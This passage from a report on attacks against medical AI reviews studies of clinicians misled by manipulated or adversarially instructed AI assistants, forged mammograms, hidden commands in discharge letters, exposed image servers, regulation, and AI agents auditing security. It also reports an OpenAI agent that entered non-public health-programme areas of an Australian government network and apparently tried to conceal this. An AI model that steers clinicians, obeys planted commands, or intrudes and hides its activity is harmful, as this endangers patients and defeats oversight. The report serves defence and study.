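A clinician may still catch an attack that gets past the filters and fixed rules. If a model calls a healthy lung cancerous, the doctor may look at the scan, see the mistake and ignore the advice. This safeguard depends on the clinician seeing the original evidence, having time to check it, judging it independently of the AI, and being able to overrule the AI. The argument that attacks are harmless because AI only advises requires all four conditions to hold in the same case. Even with the genuine scan on the screen, a doctor can miss the error by looking only where the software points.

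### An assistant told to mislead

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted in October, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave anonymised neurocritical care cases to 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in the field. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with help from a conversational AI. Without telling the physicians, the researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed on both sets of options.

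Across 2,485 decision points, physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the aligned assistant and 49% of the time with the adversarial one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. With the adversarial assistant, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the aligned one. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

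The researchers told the model to mislead, so the trial shows what a hijacked assistant could do but doesn't measure how easily an attacker could hijack one. If a command planted in a letter gave an attacker this much control in 1% of consultations, the overall rate of harmful decisions would rise by about half a percentage point. A planted command would probably give less control than the researchers had, because their model could pursue its target through a whole conversation.

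The comparison also makes the effect look larger than it would against physicians working alone, because the other assistant was steering them towards the right answer. The physicians also couldn't examine a patient or repeat a test. Even with these limitations, a fall from 83% to 25% is too large to be consistent with the claim that a doctor's final say is enough protection against a manipulated AI.

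### Seeing the original evidence

Looking at the scan helps most against invisible noise, which leaves the true finding in view. Forged findings are harder to catch.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered versions fooled a diagnostic model on 69% of the images it had first read correctly (42 of 44 removals and 209 of 319 additions). Five breast radiologists then sorted 436 images, half of them altered, into real and fake. They next spent 19 to 32 minutes studying 100 altered images beside the originals, then sorted a new set. The table shows their results before and after this training.

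| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted | Real images accepted | Time per image before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 8 seconds |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 14 seconds |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 8 seconds |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 7 seconds |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 19 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues think the training showed promise. On average, though, the share of fakes the radiologists spotted rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images they accepted fell from 83% to 78%. They judged only whether each image was real, so the study does not show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They also had no earlier mammograms or clinical notes, which might have exposed some forgeries.

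Clinicians may not see manipulated text at all. A doctor who relies on an AI assistant's summary of a long record, for example, does not open the discharge note that lists a false allergy.

### Time to check

Radiologists reading screening mammograms have little time to investigate a suspicious result. HealthManagement's *Sharper Screening* reports average reading times of 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 seconds with it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This is a sensible use of attention when the AI has not been manipulated, but an attacker who can move the flag can also draw attention away from a tumour.

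More time alone would not solve the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the fastest radiologist caught the most fakes, and the slowest caught fewer than half. The slowest was also the least experienced, so the comparison doesn't show that working faster helps.

### Judging independently of the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

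Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 82% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81% and 25%, and for inexperienced ones, 80% and 20%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high. A manipulated system might be right about every patient except the target, so clinicians would have even less reason to doubt it than the simulated AI.

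An experiment with a real product comes closer to an attack that alters only the model's copy of a scan, because its readers always saw the genuine image. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% with the AI.

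The missed cancers were probably difficult to detect, whereas an attacker might want to hide an obvious tumour that readers would catch more often. Still, readers had found most of these cancers before the AI failed to mark them. Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the misses to this difference. A 6% change in gaze seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

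False alarms had the opposite effect. Among normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% when they saw the AI's marks. In one example reported by AuntMinnie (*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*), six of ten readers marked a false finding unaided, but only two did after seeing the AI's marks, which had suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured them. Experienced screeners may therefore find it harder to resist an attack that hides a cancer than one that invents one.

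Training in AI does not remove automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received advice with deliberate errors had significantly lower reasoning scores than those who received correct advice.

### Being able to overrule it

A clinician can read the evidence correctly and still follow wrong AI advice. In a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents who had categorised a breast image correctly changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

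Legal worries add to the pressure. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied nine radiologists looking for aneurysms, weak bulges in arteries, on brain scans. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. These comments come from a few people, but they describe a pressure that a formal right to overrule the software doesn't remove. An attacker who plants a false aneurysm could cause a needless scan without convincing the radiologist that the aneurysm is real.

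### When clinicians correct the AI

The same aneurysm study also provides some of the best evidence for human review. Half of its 20 scans contained a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated the relevant artery as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false finding. The three very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times, and they still read each scan about 36 seconds faster with the AI.

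A similar difference appeared in skin diagnosis when Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians for *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The physicians were more resistant to wrong AI guidance, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), and people did better than the AI on images with atypical features or unrelated artefacts. An attack that leaves visible oddities might therefore fail more often with a physician present.

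These results seem to conflict with Barrit and colleagues' finding that experience gave no clear protection. The type of AI may explain the difference. An aneurysm detector marks a spot that an expert can inspect in seconds, whereas a conversational assistant can give reasons for a bad treatment and answer objections to it. No single trial has compared the two, so this explanation is a guess.

Clinicians who distrust AI also make mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners kept a correct diagnosis despite a wrong AI suggestion in about 5% of decisions. In 16%, they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. The AI was usually right, so examiners had many more chances to reject a correct suggestion than a wrong one. A hospital that told its staff to distrust every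 result could harm more patients than a rare attack would.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

According to Pesapane, the cheapest protection is to form an opinion before opening the AI output. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people in the dermatology study deferred more to the model when they saw its explanation first.

The best estimate of the time and accuracy lost when clinicians answer before seeing the AI's analysis comes from *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in which 70 clinicians worked through written cases. Those who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the analysis first. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants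 who had not followed the instructions. The group that saw the analysis first also scored 9 points higher on the most important decisions, the final diagnosis and next steps. A hospital that has clinicians answer first might therefore lose some accuracy when the AI is working normally. The researchers did not tamper with the AI, so the trial did not measure whether answering first protects against manipulation.

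It is uncertain how well a clinician's review protects against a manipulated AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's ratings of 200 mammograms by one category. When the six radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they showed automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. When the advice came after the radiologist's own decision, the researchers measured "anchoring bias" and found it in 33.9%. If both figures measure how often radiologists followed false advice, deciding before seeing it helped only slightly.

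Software can also undo the benefit by showing the clinician's opinion to the model. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it worked independently, and 48% of the time when it had received the clinician's answer first. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in newer models. To keep the second opinion independent, the software should record the clinician's answer but withhold it from the model until the model has given its own.

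### Sources, explanations and warning lights

Showing the passages behind an answer lets a clinician check whether they support it. This could expose a hidden command that made the model contradict its sources, but not a planted document, because the document would support the false answer. Checking also takes time. Cases took ten and a half minutes on average when Everett and colleagues' AI went first, and spending a minute on each of five passages would make them almost 50% longer.

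An explanation written by the model is a poor substitute. HospiMedica reports that people often found vague rationales more convincing, and that clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. In the Milan study, heatmaps showing which areas influenced the AI roughly halved both biases, to about 17%, but part of the improvement may be because the readers were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each output. That could help with ordinary errors, but in the 2018 experiments the attacked classifiers gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%.

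A warning from other models has done better in a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 advice, with serious errors inserted in three. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on ratings of each answer by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light should take only a moment to read because software does the checking. It would be less useful if an attacker had altered the patient's record, because the rating models might rely on the same false entry.

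### A second reader

Some screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss disagreements. Whether the second reader sees the AI's output makes a large difference. With the AI, Taib and colleagues' median reader missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 29% unaided. The chance that both of two readers miss such a cancer, if their errors are independent, is:

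both see the AI's output: 0.61 × 0.61 = 37%

only one sees it: 0.61 × 0.29 = 18%

neither sees it: 0.29 × 0.29 = 8%

Real figures would be higher, because a cancer that one reader finds hard to see is usually hard for the other too. But hiding the AI's output from one reader would still remove a shared cause of error.

A second read of 10,000 mammograms takes roughly 83 hours at about 30 seconds each, plus time to discuss disagreements. An unaided second read of the brain scans in Kim and colleagues' study would take about three minutes each, or 500 hours for 10,000. A hospital could limit second reads to high-risk decisions, such as surgery based on a single scan. If an attacker may have altered the scan in the archive, repeating the scan is a better check than rereading the same file.

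## What do working healthcare systems face, and what do the rules require?

No one has publicly confirmed a case in which an altered scan, a false sensor reading or planted text misled a medical AI system and injured a patient. Researchers and manufacturers have found weaknesses that could allow such an attack, and intruders have broken into healthcare networks for other reasons.

### Weaknesses, intrusions and harm

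In the table, a weakness means someone has found a possible way to attack a system or shown that an attack can work. An intrusion means a person or an AI agent entered or disrupted a working system without permission. The third grade is confirmed harm to a patient from a manipulated AI input, and no known case meets this definition.

| Case | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pumps with a remote control | Recall over a possible security flaw, affecting more than 90,000 users | Weakness |
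| Insulin pumps with a wireless link | Recall of more than 64,000 pumps because a stranger nearby might have been able to change the settings | Weakness |
| Bixonimania, the invented eye disease | Researchers' fake papers led a public chatbot to suggest it | Weakness in a live product |
| US hospitals, 2024 | Ransomware forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances | Intrusion |
| Australian government network, 2026 | An OpenAI agent entered non-public areas with information on the national health programme | Intrusion |

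Mitra and colleagues found the two pump recalls in the databases of the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Both recalls concerned possible attacks on the pump itself, not on an AI model. The ransomware cases in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) disrupted care by making systems unavailable. In the Australian case, which *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, the AI was the intruder. It had been researching public health spending and appeared to try to conceal its activity.

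Mitra and colleagues also counted more than 1,460 adverse events that manufacturers, hospitals and others reported for machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8%, or roughly 114, were injuries. Their examples are ordinary failures. A Bluetooth fault caused a heart monitor to miss an abnormal rhythm, and an AI algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. A diabetes app that could record the same glucose reading twice led to a recall affecting 126,271 units.

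An attacker who interfered with the same Bluetooth link could have caused the same report. The person who files it usually knows what the device did wrong, but not whether someone changed its input. In 295 entries, even the type of device problem is missing.

Harm from an attack could go unrecorded for other reasons too. If a doctor accepts a manipulated result, the patient's record shows a misdiagnosis by the doctor. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that injured nobody. Abtahi adds that a manipulated model's errors can look like known biases or a change in the patient population, and that privacy rules can make it harder to compare cases across patients and hospitals. Abtahi estimates that detecting poisoned training data would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but this estimate is not based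 on observed attacks.

A forged tumour would be easier to discover than an erased one. A biopsy may expose the forgery by finding no cancer, but an erased tumour looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis when the patient returns months later. The lack of confirmed cases makes frequent, crude attacks unlikely, especially as fraudsters have cheaper methods, but it is much weaker evidence against rare attacks on individual patients.

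### Image servers open to the internet

In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues searched the internet for DICOM servers that would accept connections from anyone. They scanned the whole IPv4 address space three times, trying five network ports (numbered entry points) that DICOM software commonly uses. Their program requested a connection without giving a username or password, then sent a C-ECHO command, which only checks whether the server responds.

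6,646 addresses appeared to run a DICOM service, but the team removed 2,625 as probable honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers) or other false signals. Of the remaining addresses, 3,979 accepted the connection and answered the command, while 42 refused the connection. Of those that answered, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves report a similar total of 3,627 servers for November and December 2025. They work for a security company and found the servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Only five of the servers used the port reserved for DICOM's standard encryption, and 321 ran a 2009 version of the OsiriX image viewer.

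The two totals agree less well than they seem to, because only one study counted servers that did not identify their software. Yaben and colleagues removed 1,194 of these as likely honeypots, since the DICOM standard requires this information. Huq and Alves kept 1,175 as "unidentified", and without those their total would be about 2,450. If Yaben and colleagues were wrong to remove theirs, the January total could be nearly 5,200.

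The January figure is also out of date. By April, about half of the services were unreachable, and fewer than 5% of those later came back. The follow-up scans revisited only services found in January, so they missed any new ones. Yaben and colleagues then notified the affected parties, but fewer than 5% of the changes they recorded between April and May meaningfully reduced the risk.

Some of the open servers may not be hospital archives. Yaben and colleagues could match only 256 to named PACS products, and many ran general toolkits that developers also build into printers and scanners. DICOM has commands for finding, downloading and storing images, so an attacker might copy an image, forge a finding and send it back. The team assumed that a server that answers a stranger's C-ECHO would also accept those commands, but did not test this because they wanted to avoid touching patient data. Whether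 a forged copy would replace the original and reach an AI model depends on the archive's software. The study found a widespread weakness, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with an image.

Yaben and colleagues also ran DICOM honeypots for 324 days. Most visitors that checked whether a decoy was responding never tried to take data. The team suspects that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left. Harmless scanners would behave the same way, so the result is weak evidence of what attackers want.

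### Old equipment, closed models and unapproved agents

Medical devices often stay in use after their software stops receiving updates. Mitra and colleagues give the example of IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in images from a retinal camera. The camera comes with a Windows 7 computer, and Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 7 in 2020. An intruder on that computer could change the image before the model reads it. A hospital may be unable to install a newer operating system itself, because the manufacturer has tested the camera only with Windows 7.

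Security weaknesses are common in medical devices. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical devices and other internet-linked hospital equipment had known critical weaknesses. They also cite a study that found 993 weaknesses in 966 medical products, with attack code publicly available for 160 of the weaknesses.

Hospitals that buy AI software also know little about the model. Manufacturers often do not disclose even the type of model. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries that manufacturers submit to FDA. They found that, for over 65% of machine-learning devices, the summary either did not explain how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or described a method they considered inadequate. A manufacturer may have done more than its summary mentions, but a hospital can't check this. The vendor may also replace the model in an update, and the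 hospital's earlier tests may then no longer apply.

Staff also add AI systems on their own. Bettelheim describes a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, conducted for Imprivata, which sells digital security. In it, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. One unapproved tool would be enough for a "yes", so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents that lack approval. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in regular use and another 44% were testing them.

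Such a tool can gain access easily. In Ontario in 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. This was an accidental disclosure, not an attack, but a hospital can't limit an agent's permissions or check what it reads if the IT department doesn't know it is there.

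Missing logs make all of these problems harder to investigate. If the software records only a model's final answer, nobody can tell later whether an error came from a planted document or from the model itself. For a RAG system, investigators need the passages it retrieved and the version of each. For an image model, they need the file it read, or at least its hash. For an agent, they need every tool call and the data it returned. Keeping full copies of these records creates another store of private patient data to protect. A hash and a reference to the original file reveal less, but they help only if the original still exists.

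### What US law requires

The main binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code. It covers companies that apply to FDA to market a "cyber device". The text on FindLaw defines this as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* summarises the duties of manufacturers, who must plan how to deal with weaknesses discovered after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates. They must also give FDA a list of each device's software components, which makes it easier to identify the affected products when someone finds a flaw in a shared component. These duties took effect in March 2023 and apply when a manufacturer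 submits a new application, so hospitals can keep using older devices that do not meet them.

Section 524B does not mention altered images or other adversarial inputs. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives more detailed recommendations on secure design, labelling and the documents to submit, but it is marked nonbinding.

FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses the problem more directly. According to Mitra and colleagues, it lists model evasion (which includes adversarial examples), data poisoning and model theft as risks. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that FDA recommends adversarial training, input checks and anomaly detection. In May 2026, the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the guidance as a draft that creates no submission requirements. But FDA can ask a manufacturer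 for more evidence while reviewing an application, so a recommendation may have some force in practice.

### What EU law requires

The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop and test software. They must also specify the minimum security measures, such as protection against unauthorised access, that the device needs to run as intended. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples.

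Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to make a model err. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as most diagnostic software requires.

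These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices. The device regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

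| Rule | Binding on medical AI now? | Demands adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Yes, for new applications for cyber devices | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | No | No, it makes recommendations |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, 2025 | No | No, it makes recommendations |
| EU medical device regulation | Yes | Not by name |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From August 2028 for medical devices | Requires protection where appropriate, but sets no particular test |
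| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Only on makers of the most powerful general models | Yes |

The clearest requirement for adversarial testing therefore applies to companies that make large general-purpose models, not to those that turn them into medical products. A general model may pass its maker's tests and still follow a hidden instruction in a discharge letter once a hospital connects it to patient records. Abtahi similarly observes that rules for clinical AI rarely require adversarial robustness tests.

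### Clinical software outside device law

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion can cover software that advises health professionals if it does not analyse medical images or signals and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Act also excludes administrative software and some software for storing health records.

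A model that reads X-rays or calculates an insulin dose from sensor readings therefore generally remains a device. A RAG assistant that answers doctors' questions and shows its sources may fall outside the definition, depending on its design and stated purpose. A tool that only drafts clinical notes may also fall outside it. A general chatbot is usually outside device law unless its maker intends it for medical use, even if patients ask it about their symptoms. EU device law also excludes general-purpose software, even when hospitals use it.

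The US exclusion relies on the professional's ability to judge the advice, but a planted document can supply both the false answer and the source that seems to support it. Section 524B does not cover software outside the definition, and the makers of such software have no duty to report harm to FDA's device database. Failures of some of the products most exposed to attacks through text are therefore among the least likely to appear in official records.

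### Testing before use

Even where no rule demands it, a hospital can test a model before using it. Many lack the expertise. In June 2026, Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, examined whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions, including an outline of each attack's algorithm but no working code. It had to write and run the tests, then combine the results into a Security Posture Score:

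score = 100 × (0.35*F* + 0.25*M* + 0.20*C* + 0.20*B*)

All four parts run from 0 to 1. *F* measures resistance to FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. *M* measures how hard it is to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data, and *C* measures how closely the predicted risks match actual outcomes. *B* is based on how many small steps a patient's data must be moved towards an example from the opposite class before the prediction changes.

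Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 audits correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six combinations of model and data, and its 18 runs cost about $12. GPT-4o submitted nothing in five runs and an empty file in another. In the seventh failure, it measured all four parts correctly but combined them wrongly, reporting 34.84 instead of 56.84, so a hospital using such an agent would have to check its arithmetic.

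The results show that agents can follow a detailed audit plan, but not that the plan identifies safe models. *F* equals 1 minus the fall in AUC, so a model that FGSM reduces from perfect ranking (an AUC of 1) to guessing (0.5) still gets an *F* of 0.5. If the other parts of its score were perfect, it would score 82.5 overall, above the 80 at which the scheme rates a model fit for production. Eniolade says that such a model would have an *F* near zero, which contradicts the formula. Nobody has independently reviewed the scheme, which comes from another paper by the same author.

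The FGSM test was also weak for some of the models. The agents computed the attack on a simple substitute model, and two hardened models got a perfect *F*. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether the hardening worked or the attack was ineffective. All six audits used simple classifiers on tables of patient data, so none covered image networks, language models, planted documents or agents with tools. The auditor also needs the model file, which hospitals usually don't have for the closed products they buy.

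Eniolade recorded each run's result and total usage but not the commands the agent ran, so the explanations for GPT-4o's failures are inferences.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* proposes checks that a hospital could apply to a purchased language model. IT staff would first verify where the model and its training data came from and whether anyone had tested the model for backdoors. A clinical committee would then evaluate its reasoning on cases typical of the department that will use it. If the model passed, the hospital would first use it for a narrow task. The review does not test how many compromised models these checks would catch.

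A hospital can also test the whole product without access to the model's parameters. Staff could add a false guideline, an altered scan and a discharge letter containing a hidden command to a copy of the system with no real patients, then see which wrong results reach the clinician's screen or the ordering system. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the hospital could be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. That figure would not apply to an attacker who studied the product and invented a new attack. The hospital would need to repeat the tests after each major update.

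### After a suspected attack

The FDA says that manufacturers and healthcare organisations are both responsible for reducing cybersecurity risks to patients, so a hospital needs its own plan and a contact at each vendor. The steps below are based on how the attacks work and have not been tested as a protocol.

Staff should first isolate the affected system. This means removing an agent's ability to place orders, send messages or change records, or cutting the connection that delivers suspect files to an image model. They should save the logs, input files and agent memory before restarting or wiping anything, because these may be the only evidence of what the model received. Isolating an insulin pump takes more care, because a patient who loses automatic dosing must have another way to get insulin.

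The hospital then returns to manual care, as hospitals hit by ransomware in 2024 did when they went back to paper charts. Clinicians should not rely on the data that may have misled the model. The hospital should retrieve the original scan from the scanner or repeat the examination, patients should check their glucose on a separate meter, and pharmacists should confirm doses against their own records. Whoever makes the new decision should not see the AI's earlier marks or advice.

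Next, staff have to find the affected patients. Suppose a model reads 200 scans a day and the tampering may have started 30 days ago, so 6,000 scans are in doubt. If the logs contain a hash of every file the model read, software can compare those hashes with hashes of the scanner's originals and quickly find the altered files. Without those logs, reviewing every scan at two minutes each would take 200 hours. Patients due for surgery or taking a high-risk drug should come first. Patients whom the model wrongly cleared also need prompt attention, because they believe they are healthy and may not come back on their own.

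To restore the system, the hospital needs a backup made before the tampering began. It must also remove the false material wherever it has spread, including the retriever's index, summaries that an agent saved and records sent to other clinics. Staff should change any stolen passwords, revoke compromised signing keys and repeat the original attack on a test copy to confirm that it fails. They can then bring the system back in stages, switching on an agent's ordering tools last. The hospital should also report the attack to the manufacturer and the regulator, because other hospitals may be running the same vulnerable software.
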